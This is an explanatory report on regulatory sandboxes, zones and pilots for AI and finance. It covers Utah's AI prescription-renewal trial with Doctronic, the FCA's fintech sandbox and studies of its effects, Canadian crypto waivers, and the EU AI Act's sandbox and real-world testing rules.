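# Regulatory sandboxes for AI and the spread of effects beyond the test boundary

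## What regulatory sandboxes, zones and pilots are, and what can cross their boundaries

A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Governments use sandboxes when a product does not fit rules written before it existed and nobody yet knows whether the product or the rules should change. Special economic zones and pilot cities apply a similar idea to places. A special economic zone is a defined area where business, tax or customs rules differ from those in the rest of the country. A pilot city is one where a government tries a policy or technology before deciding whether to adopt it more widely.

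Every such trial has a test boundary, which is the set of limits on who takes part, where, for how long, at what scale and under which rules. Spillover is any effect of the trial, good or bad, on people, firms or places outside that boundary.

### What each kind of trial is for

The UK's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, modelling it on clinical trials for medicines, as Ahern recounts in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025). Sandboxes have since spread well beyond finance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025 count of more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or other technology, 31 of them national schemes for AI.

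The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, acknowledges that no definition of a regulatory sandbox is universally accepted. The usual definition includes a waiver, which is a regulator's temporary promise not to apply or enforce a given rule against a participant, but some sandboxes offer none. The EU's blockchain sandbox gives companies legal advice and exempts nobody from existing law, as Ciarravano and Seferi note in *Cybersecurity Of and Through Regulatory Sandboxes*. On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed on common principles that allow both kinds, which The Brussels Times reported in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are non-binding, and the EU's AI Act has its own legal definition of a sandbox. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the September proposal behind the principles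 as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

Firms use supervised testing in a sandbox to learn how the rules apply to their products and to get those products to market, while regulators use it to gather evidence about whether the rules need to change. These aims can conflict. Ahern observes this tension in financial regulators, who now promote new entrants as well as limiting risk, as the public expects.

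Governments set up special economic zones mainly to attract investment, and the jobs and exports that follow. China set up the best-known one in 1980 in Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong, and offered foreign investors lower taxes and freer rules than elsewhere in the country. Governments use pilot cities mainly to learn how a policy works. Shanghai and Chongqing began taxing some private homes in 2011, while the rest of China waited to see what would happen.

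### A medical adviser on trial in Utah

The example from here on is an AI trial in Utah. Doctronic, an American company, runs an online AI health assistant, and in October 2025 it signed an agreement with the state that lets the assistant renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the trial as the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system legally takes part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

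The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the full procedure. A patient opens an account on a website, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photograph with records from Surescripts, a national prescription data network, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days directly to the patient's pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. The software may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew prescriptions for controlled substances.

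Without a waiver, this would break Utah's licensing rules, because the software holds no licence. But the state could waive only its own law. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, though the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The trial therefore depends on Utah's written promise and on continued restraint by the FDA, which has not signed any agreement.

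### Why the word "sandbox" misleads

Ciarravano and Seferi trace the legal term "sandbox" to programming, where it means an isolated computing environment. A program runs inside it without access to the main system, so a faulty or hostile program cannot do damage there. A regulatory sandbox does not provide the containment the word suggests. It grants permission to test a product, and the product usually has to reach real people for the test to be useful. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* describes tests "with real consumers under relaxed regulatory conditions".

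Doctronic's assistant was already in public use before its trial in Utah's AI sandbox, although Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox* describes the scheme as "a small, supervised space to try something before it goes out into the world". According to the company, the assistant had handled more than 14 million chats before the trial, and the company had doctors on call in all 50 states. Utah admitted one new use of the assistant to the sandbox, and the agreement does not affect the company's other services.

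The two kinds of sandbox can coexist. Doctronic must keep its test data systems separate from its live ones, which is isolation in the programmer's sense. That requirement protects confidential data from leaks, but the prescription renewals still go to real pharmacies, and patients take the medication.

### The five limits and who enforces them

The Utah agreement puts all five limits into practice, though they do not all depend on the same people.

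| Limit | In the Doctronic trial | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | One company and one product; patients with a verified prescription | The state's AI office and its licensing division, which both sign; the company, which checks each patient |
| Territory | Utah residents and pharmacists licensed in Utah | The company when it admits patients; the state through audits |
| Time | Twelve months, with extension on request | The AI office, which can also end the trial on any day |
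| Scale | A fixed drug list and staged checks by doctors | The company's software and doctors; the AI office, which approves the move to lighter checks |
| Rules | Waiver of named state provisions on licensing and telehealth | The licensing division for what it has waived; courts, federal agencies and other states for everything else |

The limits on time and rules are the firmest, because they are the state's own acts. When the term runs out or the office ends the agreement, the promise lapses and the company again faces the ordinary penalties if it keeps using the software for renewals. This does not switch the software off. The penalties give a registered company with investors a strong reason to stop, but they do not deter someone who has a copy and cannot be found.

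The limits on territory and scale depend more on the company. Its software decides whom to admit and which drugs to renew, and the state learns of errors through monthly reports, complaints and audits. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that officials verify the key figures in the reports, but an audit finds a breach only after it has happened.

Not every sandbox has to set all five boundaries. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, requires each agreement to specify limits on the scope of use, which "may include" the number of users and geographic limits. The department's public description is stricter than the law and lists both as required in every agreement. Doctronic's agreement names Utah residents, but its terms on scale mostly regulate how closely doctors check renewals. In the original version, a doctor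 reviewed every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviewed every decision afterwards, and after that a doctor sampled 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The agreement does not cap the number of patients who can join at that last stage.

Limits can also change during a trial. The Utah Department of Commerce has since changed the first threshold, which used to be 250 filled prescriptions across all drugs. Each group of medicines now needs 250 of its own before it can advance. Two drugs are no longer on the list. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the amended law allows two. The original term ended in October 2026, and any continuation requires a new decision by the office.

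### What can cross the boundary

People and money cross most easily, because nobody checks them at a state line. A patient can renew a blood-pressure drug in Salt Lake City and move to Idaho the following week with a 90-day supply, leaving an Idaho doctor to treat any side effects. An investor encouraged by the state's approval can put money into the company, which may spend it anywhere.

Information can cross the boundary in at least two ways. Officials and journalists publish what the trial finds, and other governments read it. Information can also spread through the AI system itself. Doctronic's proposal includes using clinical outcomes to train its AI, so the experience of patients in Utah could change the advice that a patient in Ohio receives. The agreement bars the company from using patients' data for advertising or other commercial purposes, even with the names removed, but the provisions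 on feedback and data use don't settle whether that ban covers training a commercial product.

A copy of the technology can also leave while the company stays where it is. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Someone who obtained the adviser's weights could offer the adviser to patients in Texas without the doctors' checks. A rival could partly reproduce the adviser without stealing the weights by training its own model on the adviser's answers, a technique called distillation.

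Some systems also take actions that can directly affect people outside the test. The Utah adviser queries a national records network and sends orders to pharmacies, so an error, or a user who manipulates it, could lead it to look up or renew the prescription of someone who never enrolled. The risk grows with a system's access and with the number of steps it takes before a person checks its work.

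A regulatory waiver covers only the laws of the state that grants it. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a company with a waiver in Utah has no protection against liability under California or federal law. What the company produces under the waiver may still cross state lines. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asks whether AI-renewed prescriptions can transfer to other states and whether pharmacies there should treat them differently. A pharmacist in Nevada who receives such a transfer has to decide how much weight to give Utah's permission.

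Effects can also spread through markets, without any contact with the product. If patients come to expect a renewal within minutes, clinics that charge for a visit lose income, and other companies seek the same terms. Utah's refill trials now include two more companies, Legion Health and August AI. A third, Nolla Health, has permission to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, which goes beyond renewing what a doctor has already prescribed.

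### Wanted and unwanted spillover

A trial with no outside effects would fail by its founders' own standards. Utah's law requires the programme to produce findings and recommendations for legislation, and legislation binds companies that never took part. This has already happened once, when the legislature passed a law on mental-health chatbots after the programme spent its first half-year on mental health, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes. Imitation by other states is also welcome. TechBuzz News (2026) reported that the results of the Doctronic trial would be public and could serve as a model for them.

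The unwanted kind of spillover is harm to people who never joined the trial. A patient in the trial learns beforehand that the adviser is an AI, agrees to take part and can ask for a human doctor at any point. If the adviser wrongly renews cyclobenzaprine, a muscle relaxant on its list that can cause drowsiness, the patient could fall asleep at the wheel and hit another driver who had none of those choices. The agreement addresses injury to third parties, but it gives them only the right they already had to sue the company afterwards. It also requires the company to protect the state offices from claims.

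Both kinds often spread by the same route. Another state can learn from Utah's trial, but it can also copy the trial before there is anything to learn from it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the trial. The state replied a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). A state that had copied the original terms by then would have adopted the threshold of 250 cases across all drugs, which Utah has since abandoned.

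A bounded trial can prevent some of these crossings but can only observe others. Utah can refuse to extend its waiver, and it can require a doctor to sign a renewal before it is issued. For much of the rest, it relies on Doctronic to report complaints from users and any bad outcome of a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". That duty would cover the patient who moved to Idaho only if the company heard about the outcome, and it would not cover a rival's imitation of the adviser.

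## How fintech sandboxes limit a trial, and what they achieved

Financial regulators have run sandboxes for longer than anyone else, and their job is easier than that of Utah's officials because they can count a firm's customers, cap what each one puts in and make the firm refund losses. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator behind the first sandbox, designed it in 2015 to help new firms compete with established ones. It believed that uncertainty about the rules was holding new firms back, but it relied on figures from medicine. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) cites research on medical technology in which such uncertainty lengthened the time to market by about a third, and research on drug companies in which it cut valuations by about 15 per cent.

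### From application to exit

A firm applies with a testing plan and must meet the five conditions in the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*. The product must fall within the regulator's remit and serve UK customers, differ clearly from what is already on sale, and promise consumers a better deal. The firm must be ready to test with real customers and need the sandbox to do so. The FCA counts it against a firm's readiness if the firm cannot offer customers proper redress.

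These checks keep the weakest products away from the public. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the FCA accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied in the first year. Nine of the 50 never ran a test, some because they could not sign up the partners they needed.

Most start-ups then need a licence, because UK law forbids regulated financial business without one. The FCA gives them a restricted authorisation, which has lighter requirements than a full one and covers only the agreed test. The restrictions cap the volume of business at the figure in the testing plan. A start-up that keeps adding customers beyond that figure exceeds its licence and may not get the full authorisation it needs to launch.

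A firm that already has a licence worries instead that the regulator will later punish it for something it did in the trial. The FCA can give such a firm guidance on how a rule applies, or promise in a letter to take no enforcement action over the test. If the test would clearly break a rule, the FCA can waive that rule if compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not serve the rule's purpose, and the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives. In 2015 it could not waive rules that came from EU law, much as Utah cannot waive federal law.

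These promises limit only the firm's legal risk, and a waiver can increase the customer's risk. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme can compensate customers when a financial firm fails, but the FCA warned that where it had waived a rule, the scheme would pay only if the firm had breached general law, for instance through negligence.

Limits on the number of customers and the length of the test do more to protect the public. The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* provide for a strict limit on the size of a test and suggest that it last three to six months. The test must still be large and long enough to produce statistically useful data. A short test can miss harms that are slow to appear. A missing payment shows up within days, but bad pension advice can take decades to do damage, and by then the firm may have advised thousands of people outside the test.

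Under the same standards, ordinary retail customers should not bear any of the risks of a test. They keep access to the compensation scheme and can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Only sophisticated customers may agree to limit their claims.

The FCA adds further safeguards to suit each product. In most tests of automated financial advice, qualified advisers checked the software's recommendations, as doctors in Utah checked Doctronic's first renewals. One firm sent customers their automated report immediately, but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. The delay gave the adviser time to catch a mistake before it cost anyone money.

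Every firm also needs an exit plan for closing the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm in the first year used its plan because too few people had signed up. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a firm now normally tests for around six months and has another three to submit a final report. If the test has gone well, the firm can apply to have its restrictions lifted.

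The cap ends at that point. About 90 per cent of the firms that completed a test in the first group continued towards a wider launch, with any faults the test had missed still in their products.

### Why a cap on accounts limits the loss

If a trial has *N* customers and none of them can lose more than *L* pounds, their total loss cannot exceed *N* × *L*. If 200 people each send £500 through a new payment service, they can lose at most £100,000. The FCA required many of the firms testing transfers through digital currencies to guarantee full refunds. With 200 such customers, a firm with £100,000 in reserve could honour that guarantee even if every transfer were lost.

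The calculation only works if *L* is known and reasonably small. One firm in the sandbox promised that if it didn't sell a customer's home within 90 days, it would lend the customer 95 per cent of the home's market value without interest. With ten homes worth £300,000 each, such a firm could have to lend up to £2.85 million. The FCA therefore made the firm hold extra capital to cover the loans it might have to make.

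Insurance losses are harder still to limit, since even in a trial with few policyholders, a customer who pays £30 a month may claim hundreds of thousands of pounds. Many of the firms that wanted to underwrite their own policies in the sandbox could not meet the requirements for becoming an insurer, which the FCA did not drop for small trials. They could instead sell policies underwritten by an established insurer, which would be able to pay large claims.

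Some losses also reach people who have no account with the firm. One test gave people on benefits an app for paying rent, council tax and energy bills. If a rent payment failed, the landlord would miss only one tenant's rent. A refund would largely make up for that, but not for the harm to the tenant if they were evicted. The FCA also limits the scale of tests to protect the financial system as a whole, because the collapse of a firm with a few hundred customers is unlikely to bring down its bank.

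The same cap does less in medicine. It limits how many people take a drug, but no refund undoes an injury.

### Whether participants raised more money

The FCA reported in 2017 that at least 40 per cent of the firms that completed a test in the first group received investment during or after it. That figure has no comparison group, and the FCA had picked promising firms, which attract investors anyway.

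The FCA admitted firms in groups, at different dates. This allowed economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, to compare firms that had entered with similar firms that had not yet done so. The comparison reduces the bias that arises because the FCA chooses better firms. Their study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), found that firms raised 15 per cent more capital after entering. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 per cent, which would turn a 10 per cent chance into a 15 per cent one. Entry also increased survival and patenting.

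Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox helps because investors learn more about a young firm and worry less about the cost of regulation. They do not rule out the simpler explanation that investors treat admission as a stamp of approval. In that case, some of the money might otherwise have gone to equally good firms that the FCA turned down.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a result less flattering to participants. They distinguished "screening", where the sandbox attracts and admits firms that are already better, from "momentum", where firms improve after taking part. They paired each sandbox firm with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year, and compared the two groups before and after entry. They had 46 pairs for company size and 38 for fundraising, drawn from the firms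 that entered between 2016 and 2019.

The sandbox firms were clearly stronger, with 22 employees on average, against 11 in the other group, and about 17 per cent of them raising capital in an average quarter, against 13 per cent. But they did not improve significantly after entry on any measure. When Hellmann and colleagues compared sandbox firms only with one another, they found a weak rise in employees after entry but still no clear gain in fundraising.

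The two studies' findings on the amount of money raised are compatible. Hellmann and colleagues' estimate for the period after entry is positive, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about two-fifths to a tripling, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 15 per cent.

The two studies do seem to differ on whether entering a sandbox makes a firm more likely to raise any money. In Hellmann and colleagues' sample, about 20 per cent of sandbox firms raised capital in an average quarter before entry, so the 50 per cent increase found in the other study would add 10 percentage points. Hellmann and colleagues estimate a fall of 1.4 points, and the upper end of their confidence interval is a rise of about 6 points. The gap would be smaller if the firms in the other study started from a much lower rate.

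Hellmann and colleagues attribute at least part of the difference to the statistical models. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with fixed characteristics of the firm, so their main "after entry" figure may describe one reference type of firm, whereas Hellmann and colleagues estimated a single average for all firms.

The choice of firms probably matters too. Hellmann and colleagues kept only sandbox firms with data from both before and after entry, and only outside firms with data for the same periods as the sandbox firm they were matched with. Firms that collapsed early tend to be missing from such a sample. If the sandbox helps firms survive, as Cornelli and colleagues found, this comparison misses part of the benefit.

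Timing is a problem for both designs, because a firm may apply to the sandbox when it is nearly ready to launch, which is also when it looks for investors. The evidence that sandbox firms were stronger to begin with is therefore better than the evidence that the sandbox strengthened them. The sandbox may well have helped some firms raise money, but the estimate of 50 per cent looks too high.

### Start-ups outside the sandbox

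Competitors can learn from a trial despite the cap on customers, and the FCA wanted them to. Hellmann and colleagues looked for this spillover by counting new high-growth start-ups, excluding the sandbox firms, in 23 industries each quarter from 2015 to 2020. They then compared each industry with its own past, after removing changes that affected all industries in the same quarter.

For each additional firm that entered the sandbox, about 10 per cent more start-ups appeared in its industry two quarters later. The effect was about 6 per cent after three quarters, with weaker statistical support, and was no longer significant after four. In a similar panel of 18 industries, the number of firms outside the sandbox that raised capital was about 4 per cent higher four quarters after a sandbox entry, with no significant change before then. Neither measure had risen significantly in the year before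 the firm entered, which is evidence against firms simply having joined the sandbox after their industry had begun to boom.

Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the outsiders copied solutions the regulator had already accepted. In their example, the UK's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which sells small stakes in young companies to the public, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves by taking short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone starting a rival platform then knew that the regulator would probably accept the same arrangement, and did not have to pay to find out.

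This mechanism is plausible, but it is hard to see how one small firm, such as a payments company with a capped trial, could raise the number of new businesses by 10 per cent in industries as broad as those in the panel. Of the 46 sandbox firms in the matched sample, 20 belonged to general computer programming or other information technology services. The industries with at least one sandbox firm contained about half of the high-growth start-ups in the data.

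Something else may have encouraged both the sandbox firm and the newcomers. For example, the UK's Open Banking scheme was getting nine banks to share customers' account data with other firms, which would have favoured some industries more than others. The method removes shocks common to every industry but not uneven ones like this. The spillover is probably real, since firms copy one another, but its size is much less certain than the finding suggests.

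### What consumers and regulators got out of it

Wolf-Georg Ringe, a professor of law and finance at the University of Hamburg, made the best-known case for extending sandboxes to AI on the Oxford Law Blogs (2023). He argues that regulators can adjust a sandbox quickly, while legislation is slow to pass and hard to change, and notes that the EU drafted its AI Act before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. In his view, sandboxes get firms to market sooner and with more legal certainty, give consumers safeguards, and let regulators learn about the technology by working with the people who build it. Ringe also wants regulators to have substantial freedom to depart from existing rules, because he thinks a sandbox would attract few companies otherwise. He concedes that a proper sandbox is expensive and that poor safeguards or inconsistent treatment could undermine it, but he thinks the benefits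 far outweigh these drawbacks.

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University in Washington, disputes most of this in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a 2025 review of the first decade. Her main objection is that researchers have measured the wrong thing. Funding and patents indicate whether a sandbox is good for the firms in it, but not whether consumers are better off or whether regulators now write better rules. Cornelli and colleagues themselves caution that their results do not prove that sandboxes increase welfare overall. Hellmann and colleagues' evidence is also limited to firms, though it includes some outside the sandbox.

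Some tests measured what happened to customers. In the first year, users of one savings product saved at a significantly higher rate than a comparable control group. Another firm used a digital currency to send money from the UK to South Africa at rates 5 to 50 per cent better than the best alternative, and every transfer took less than an hour. These are real benefits, but the FCA was reporting on its own programme, and a few good products do not show whether the programme is worthwhile. Finding out would require following customers for years after the firms left the sandbox and comparing them with customers of similar firms that never entered. Dardykina (2025), in *Is There Enough Sand in the Sandbox?*, complains that nobody made a genuine effort to evaluate sandboxes before the EU decided to use them for AI.

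Allen is also sceptical about what regulators learn. Firms choose whether to apply, so officials learn nothing from a sandbox about companies that built their product to comply with the law from the start, or about those that insist the law does not apply to them. Officials who have picked and helped a firm may also start to want it to succeed, and she worries that they will then judge it less critically and share less with other regulators. She notes that only two of 38 applicants reached a live test in an attempt at cross-border testing.

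Her alternative is for the regulator to give advice without relaxing any rules. She cites a 2019 report for the United Nations, which found that regulators could resolve most of the questions that came up in sandboxes without a live test. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for the report had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needed. Her argument is strong where a firm mainly wants to know how a rule applies, but weaker where nobody can know how a product will behave until real customers use it, as with automated advice. The FCA seems to accept part of the argument, because it now looks less favourably on applicants whose questions can be answered without live testing.

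### Canada's long exemptions

The clearest evidence about consumers comes from Canada, where securities regulators used sandboxes to work out how to supervise platforms for trading cryptoassets such as bitcoin. The regulators waived or modified rules for individual firms in the sandbox, and kept doing so long after the platforms had nominally left (Sarro, 2025, *Sandbox Fictions*). When Sarro was writing, 19 platforms were still operating under individual waivers.

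The Canadian crypto platforms were no longer small trials. Many investors use such platforms to trade and hold cryptoassets, so the products reached the wider public while the waivers were still in place. In the UK scheme, a firm that wants to grow has to ask the regulator to lift its restrictions and then meet the full requirements. The Canadian platforms could grow under their waivers because the regulators had not replaced the waivers with general rules.

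The waivers protected customers from the worst danger, that a platform's managers would steal or lose customers' assets, as happened at the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX, which collapsed in 2019, and at FTX in 2022. Sarro credits the regulators with reducing that risk but finds that they were much slower to address unfamiliar risks. They tended to act only when a risk resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or after the harm to customers had become serious enough to attract public attention.

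The terms also differed between platforms, sometimes without public explanation. In 2023 and 2024 the regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, after stating publicly that it appeared to break the terms. A customer could not have learned from the waiver what the platform was allowed to do in practice.

Canada's experience supports Allen's view of what regulators learn, since years of close supervision did not make them much better at anticipating new risks. It does not show that waivers themselves are a mistake. Sarro himself proposes deciding in advance when general rules must replace individual waivers, and monitoring products after they leave the sandbox. He would also stop treating innovation as a goal in its own right and use sandboxes to look for better ways to protect consumers. Ringe's argument for flexibility could accommodate all of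 this, but waivers would need a firm end date, and the regulator would need to have a replacement ready by then.

### The FCA's trials of AI

Since 2025 the FCA has run two schemes for AI in finance, only one of which offers products to customers. The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* describes the other, which is closer to a software sandbox. Firms develop their systems in a secure cloud environment, using synthetic and curated data that imitate real financial records. The chipmaker NVIDIA supports the scheme, and the AI company Anthropic gives the second group of firms access to its Claude models. The FCA had proposed a similar "virtual sandbox" in 2015 and pointed out that it poses no risk to customers. Because no real customers take part, it cannot be used to learn how they will react.

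The FCA chose 22 of 132 applicants for the first group, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and 21 of 199 for the second, which finishes at the end of December 2026. The successful applicants' projects include fraud detection, compliance and payments by AI agents. The FCA says that taking part does not mean it has approved or endorsed a product. Investors seem unlikely to take notice, since they may have read admission to the original sandbox as a sign of approval.

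AI Live Testing is for firms whose systems are ready for real markets. According to Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, the first group joined in October 2025 and included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight in April, including Barclays, UBS and the credit-scoring company Experian. Advai, which specialises in testing AI systems, helps the firms manage risks and monitor their systems in use. Some products give customers credit-score insights or support with investments, while others check for money laundering or make payments through AI agents.

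There are few results to judge yet. Testing in the second group is due to end this month, and the FCA promises an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027 in *FS25/5*, its response to the consultation on the scheme. The figures published so far mostly describe how many firms wanted to take part, which was also the easiest thing to measure about the original sandbox.

The change in participants affects how limits are set. Most firms in the original sandbox were start-ups, and the FCA could write a cap on volume into the licence they needed. Barclays already has a full licence and millions of customers, so a cap on its test has to come from the conditions it agrees with the regulator. Spending limits set by each customer can still cap the total loss through a payment agent's purchases. For example, 1,000 customers with a limit of £200 each can lose at most £200,000. The same calculation can't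 measure the harm when a wrong credit score prevents someone from getting a mortgage.

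## How AI sandboxes and real-world tests are limited by law

The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring, recruitment and some other uses of AI as high-risk, and systems for these uses must meet detailed requirements before they go on sale. A firm that wants to try such a system on real people before selling it can either join a sandbox run by a public authority, under Articles 57 to 59 of the Act, or run its own real-world test under Article 60. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave governments another year to open their sandboxes and allowed real-world tests of more kinds of product.

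The FCA caps what a participant can lose in finance, but the Act sets no such cap for AI sandboxes or real-world tests, because some losses, such as a job that went to someone else, cannot be refunded. The Act relies instead on supervision, consent, a time limit and the ability to reverse the system's decisions.

### From sandbox plan to exit report

Suppose a start-up in Madrid applies to Spain's AI sandbox with software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 58 of the AI Act, the Spanish authority must reply within three months. As a small firm, the start-up pays nothing unless the project causes exceptional costs. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes Article 58 with the other amended provisions.

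The Commission adopted the detailed rules for sandboxes on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026) contains their recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. When a firm applies, authorities should consider what legal or practical difficulty it faces, how much they would learn about the sector, and whether the project serves the public. They also look at how mature and novel the project is. The start-up has the best chance of admission if it brings an unanswered legal question, such as how to show that a ranking treats disabled applicants fairly. It can appeal if the authority rejects its application.

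An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), admitted only systems that were not yet on the market or were about to undergo substantial modification. Doctronic's assistant, which the public was already using before its trial in Utah, would have qualified only if it was about to undergo such a modification.

The start-up and the authority then agree a sandbox plan. The plan sets out the trial's objectives, conditions, timeframe, methods and requirements, according to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. The draft rules also called for an end date, a list of the legal duties under examination and a note of any personal data involved. If the start-up wants to rank real applicants, the plan for that test now forms part of the sandbox plan. The Act sets no maximum stay, but the period must suit the project's complexity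 and scale, and the authority can extend it.

Article 59 lets some sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose. The project must serve a substantial public interest in a listed area, such as health, the environment, energy, transport or public administration. A hospital group could use old scans to develop a tool for detecting cancer, but a recruitment firm would probably not qualify. Developers may use personal data only if anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. They must keep the data in an isolated environment, may not share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside it, and may not use the processing to make decisions about the people concerned. They must delete the data when they leave the sandbox.

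The rules in Article 59 come closer than anything else in the Act to a sandbox in the programmer's sense. They keep the records inside the sandbox but don't cover what happens to the trained model, which the developer will want to sell. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so a few records could leave the sandbox inside the product. Data-protection law might still apply to those records, but deleting the original files, as the rules require, would not remove them from the model.

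At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the start-up's activities and their results and, on request, supplies written proof of the activities completed successfully. Under the November rules, leaving a sandbox does not count as approval and creates no presumption that the system complies with the Act. Article 57 still requires inspectors and certifiers to take the documents "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). Makers of recruitment software generally assess their own compliance, so the Madrid start-up would benefit mainly if an inspector questioned its product later.

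Other firms may never see the report, because it becomes public only if both the start-up and the authority agree. Even the Commission needs the start-up's agreement to read it. A start-up whose test went badly has little reason to consent, so the published reports are likely to be more favourable than the full set. The authority's annual report should partly correct this bias, because it must cover incidents and lessons learned, and at least an abstract must be available to the public.

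### What the shield against fines covers

Fines for breaking most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Authorities may not impose these fines on a start-up in the sandbox if it keeps to its plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. A start-up loses this protection if, for example, it ranks 5,000 applicants when its plan covers 500.

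The protection from fines extends to another law only if, in addition, the authority responsible for that law took an active part in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. The start-up handles applicants' personal data, so the data-protection authority has to be associated with the sandbox. If that authority gave no guidance, the start-up could still be fined under data-protection law.

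A participant remains liable for damage to third parties. If it follows bad advice from the authority, it is not fined, but a person harmed as a result, such as a rejected applicant, can still sue. The authority keeps its ordinary powers to order corrections, and it can suspend the test or end the firm's participation if no measure effectively reduces a significant risk.

The Act's sentence on liability covers "providers and prospective providers", but the conditions for protection mention only prospective providers. On a literal reading, a company that already sells an AI system and brings an improved version into the sandbox might have no protection. This is probably an oversight, since it would exclude firms that can take part under other provisions of the Act, but a cautious company would want the authority to confirm in writing that it is protected.

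### Guidance or exemption

Ringe wants sandboxes to relax rules, while Allen wants them only to offer advice. The EU scheme could be described either way, depending largely on what counts as a rule.

The EU AI Act's sandbox is arguably a form of guidance, because every duty in the Act continues to apply. Article 57 requires authorities to use their powers "within the limits of the relevant law", and a participant that completes the programme must still show that its system complies. The Act has no equivalent to Utah's promise to set aside a licensing requirement.

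However, a duty is weaker in practice if nobody can enforce it with a fine. Under the same provision, authorities are to use their discretion to support innovation, which encourages them to interpret vague text leniently. Article 59 permits uses of personal data that might otherwise be unlawful. Under the Act's definition, a real-world test also does not count as placing a system on the market if it meets the conditions of Article 57 or 60. A firm can therefore use a high-risk system on people before showing that the system meets the requirements.

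The scheme mainly offers guidance, but it also removes one penalty and adds two narrow permissions. This is less than Ringe wanted, and providers can get one of the permissions without joining, since Article 60 allows real-world tests outside the sandbox. Ahern lists attracting providers as one of three challenges for the scheme, along with the authorities' capacity and their coordination.

The timetable makes a sandbox's legal protection even less attractive. The rules for uses such as recruitment begin to apply on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025) by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). Until then, a firm has no high-risk requirements to break, although the Act's bans on certain practices are already in force. Guidance may be more useful in the meantime, because European standards bodies had published only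 one of the technical standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, and a firm preparing for 2027 has few other places to ask what compliance will involve.

### Real-world tests and what their limits assume

A firm that prefers to test outside a sandbox sends a plan to the market surveillance authority (the body that polices products on sale) in the country where the test will take place. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* requires the plan to describe the test's geographical reach, the population involved and the period. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the firm may go ahead, unless national law requires an explicit decision. A test could therefore be approved without anyone at an overstretched authority having read the plan.

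Before July 2026, this route was open only to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. It now also covers AI in medical devices and other products under one group of EU safety laws. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates the change to 2 August 2026. Makers of these products must still obey the existing law on testing them.

A test may last up to six months. Article 60 lets the firm extend it by up to another six without the authority's agreement, provided the firm notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. This limit works only if the system stops when the test does. The firm can switch off software on its own servers, but if an employer has installed a copy, the firm depends on the employer to delete it. The limit also works only if any serious fault appears within a year. A ranking tool that slowly narrows the range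 of people an employer hires could pass the test before anyone had enough data to see the pattern.

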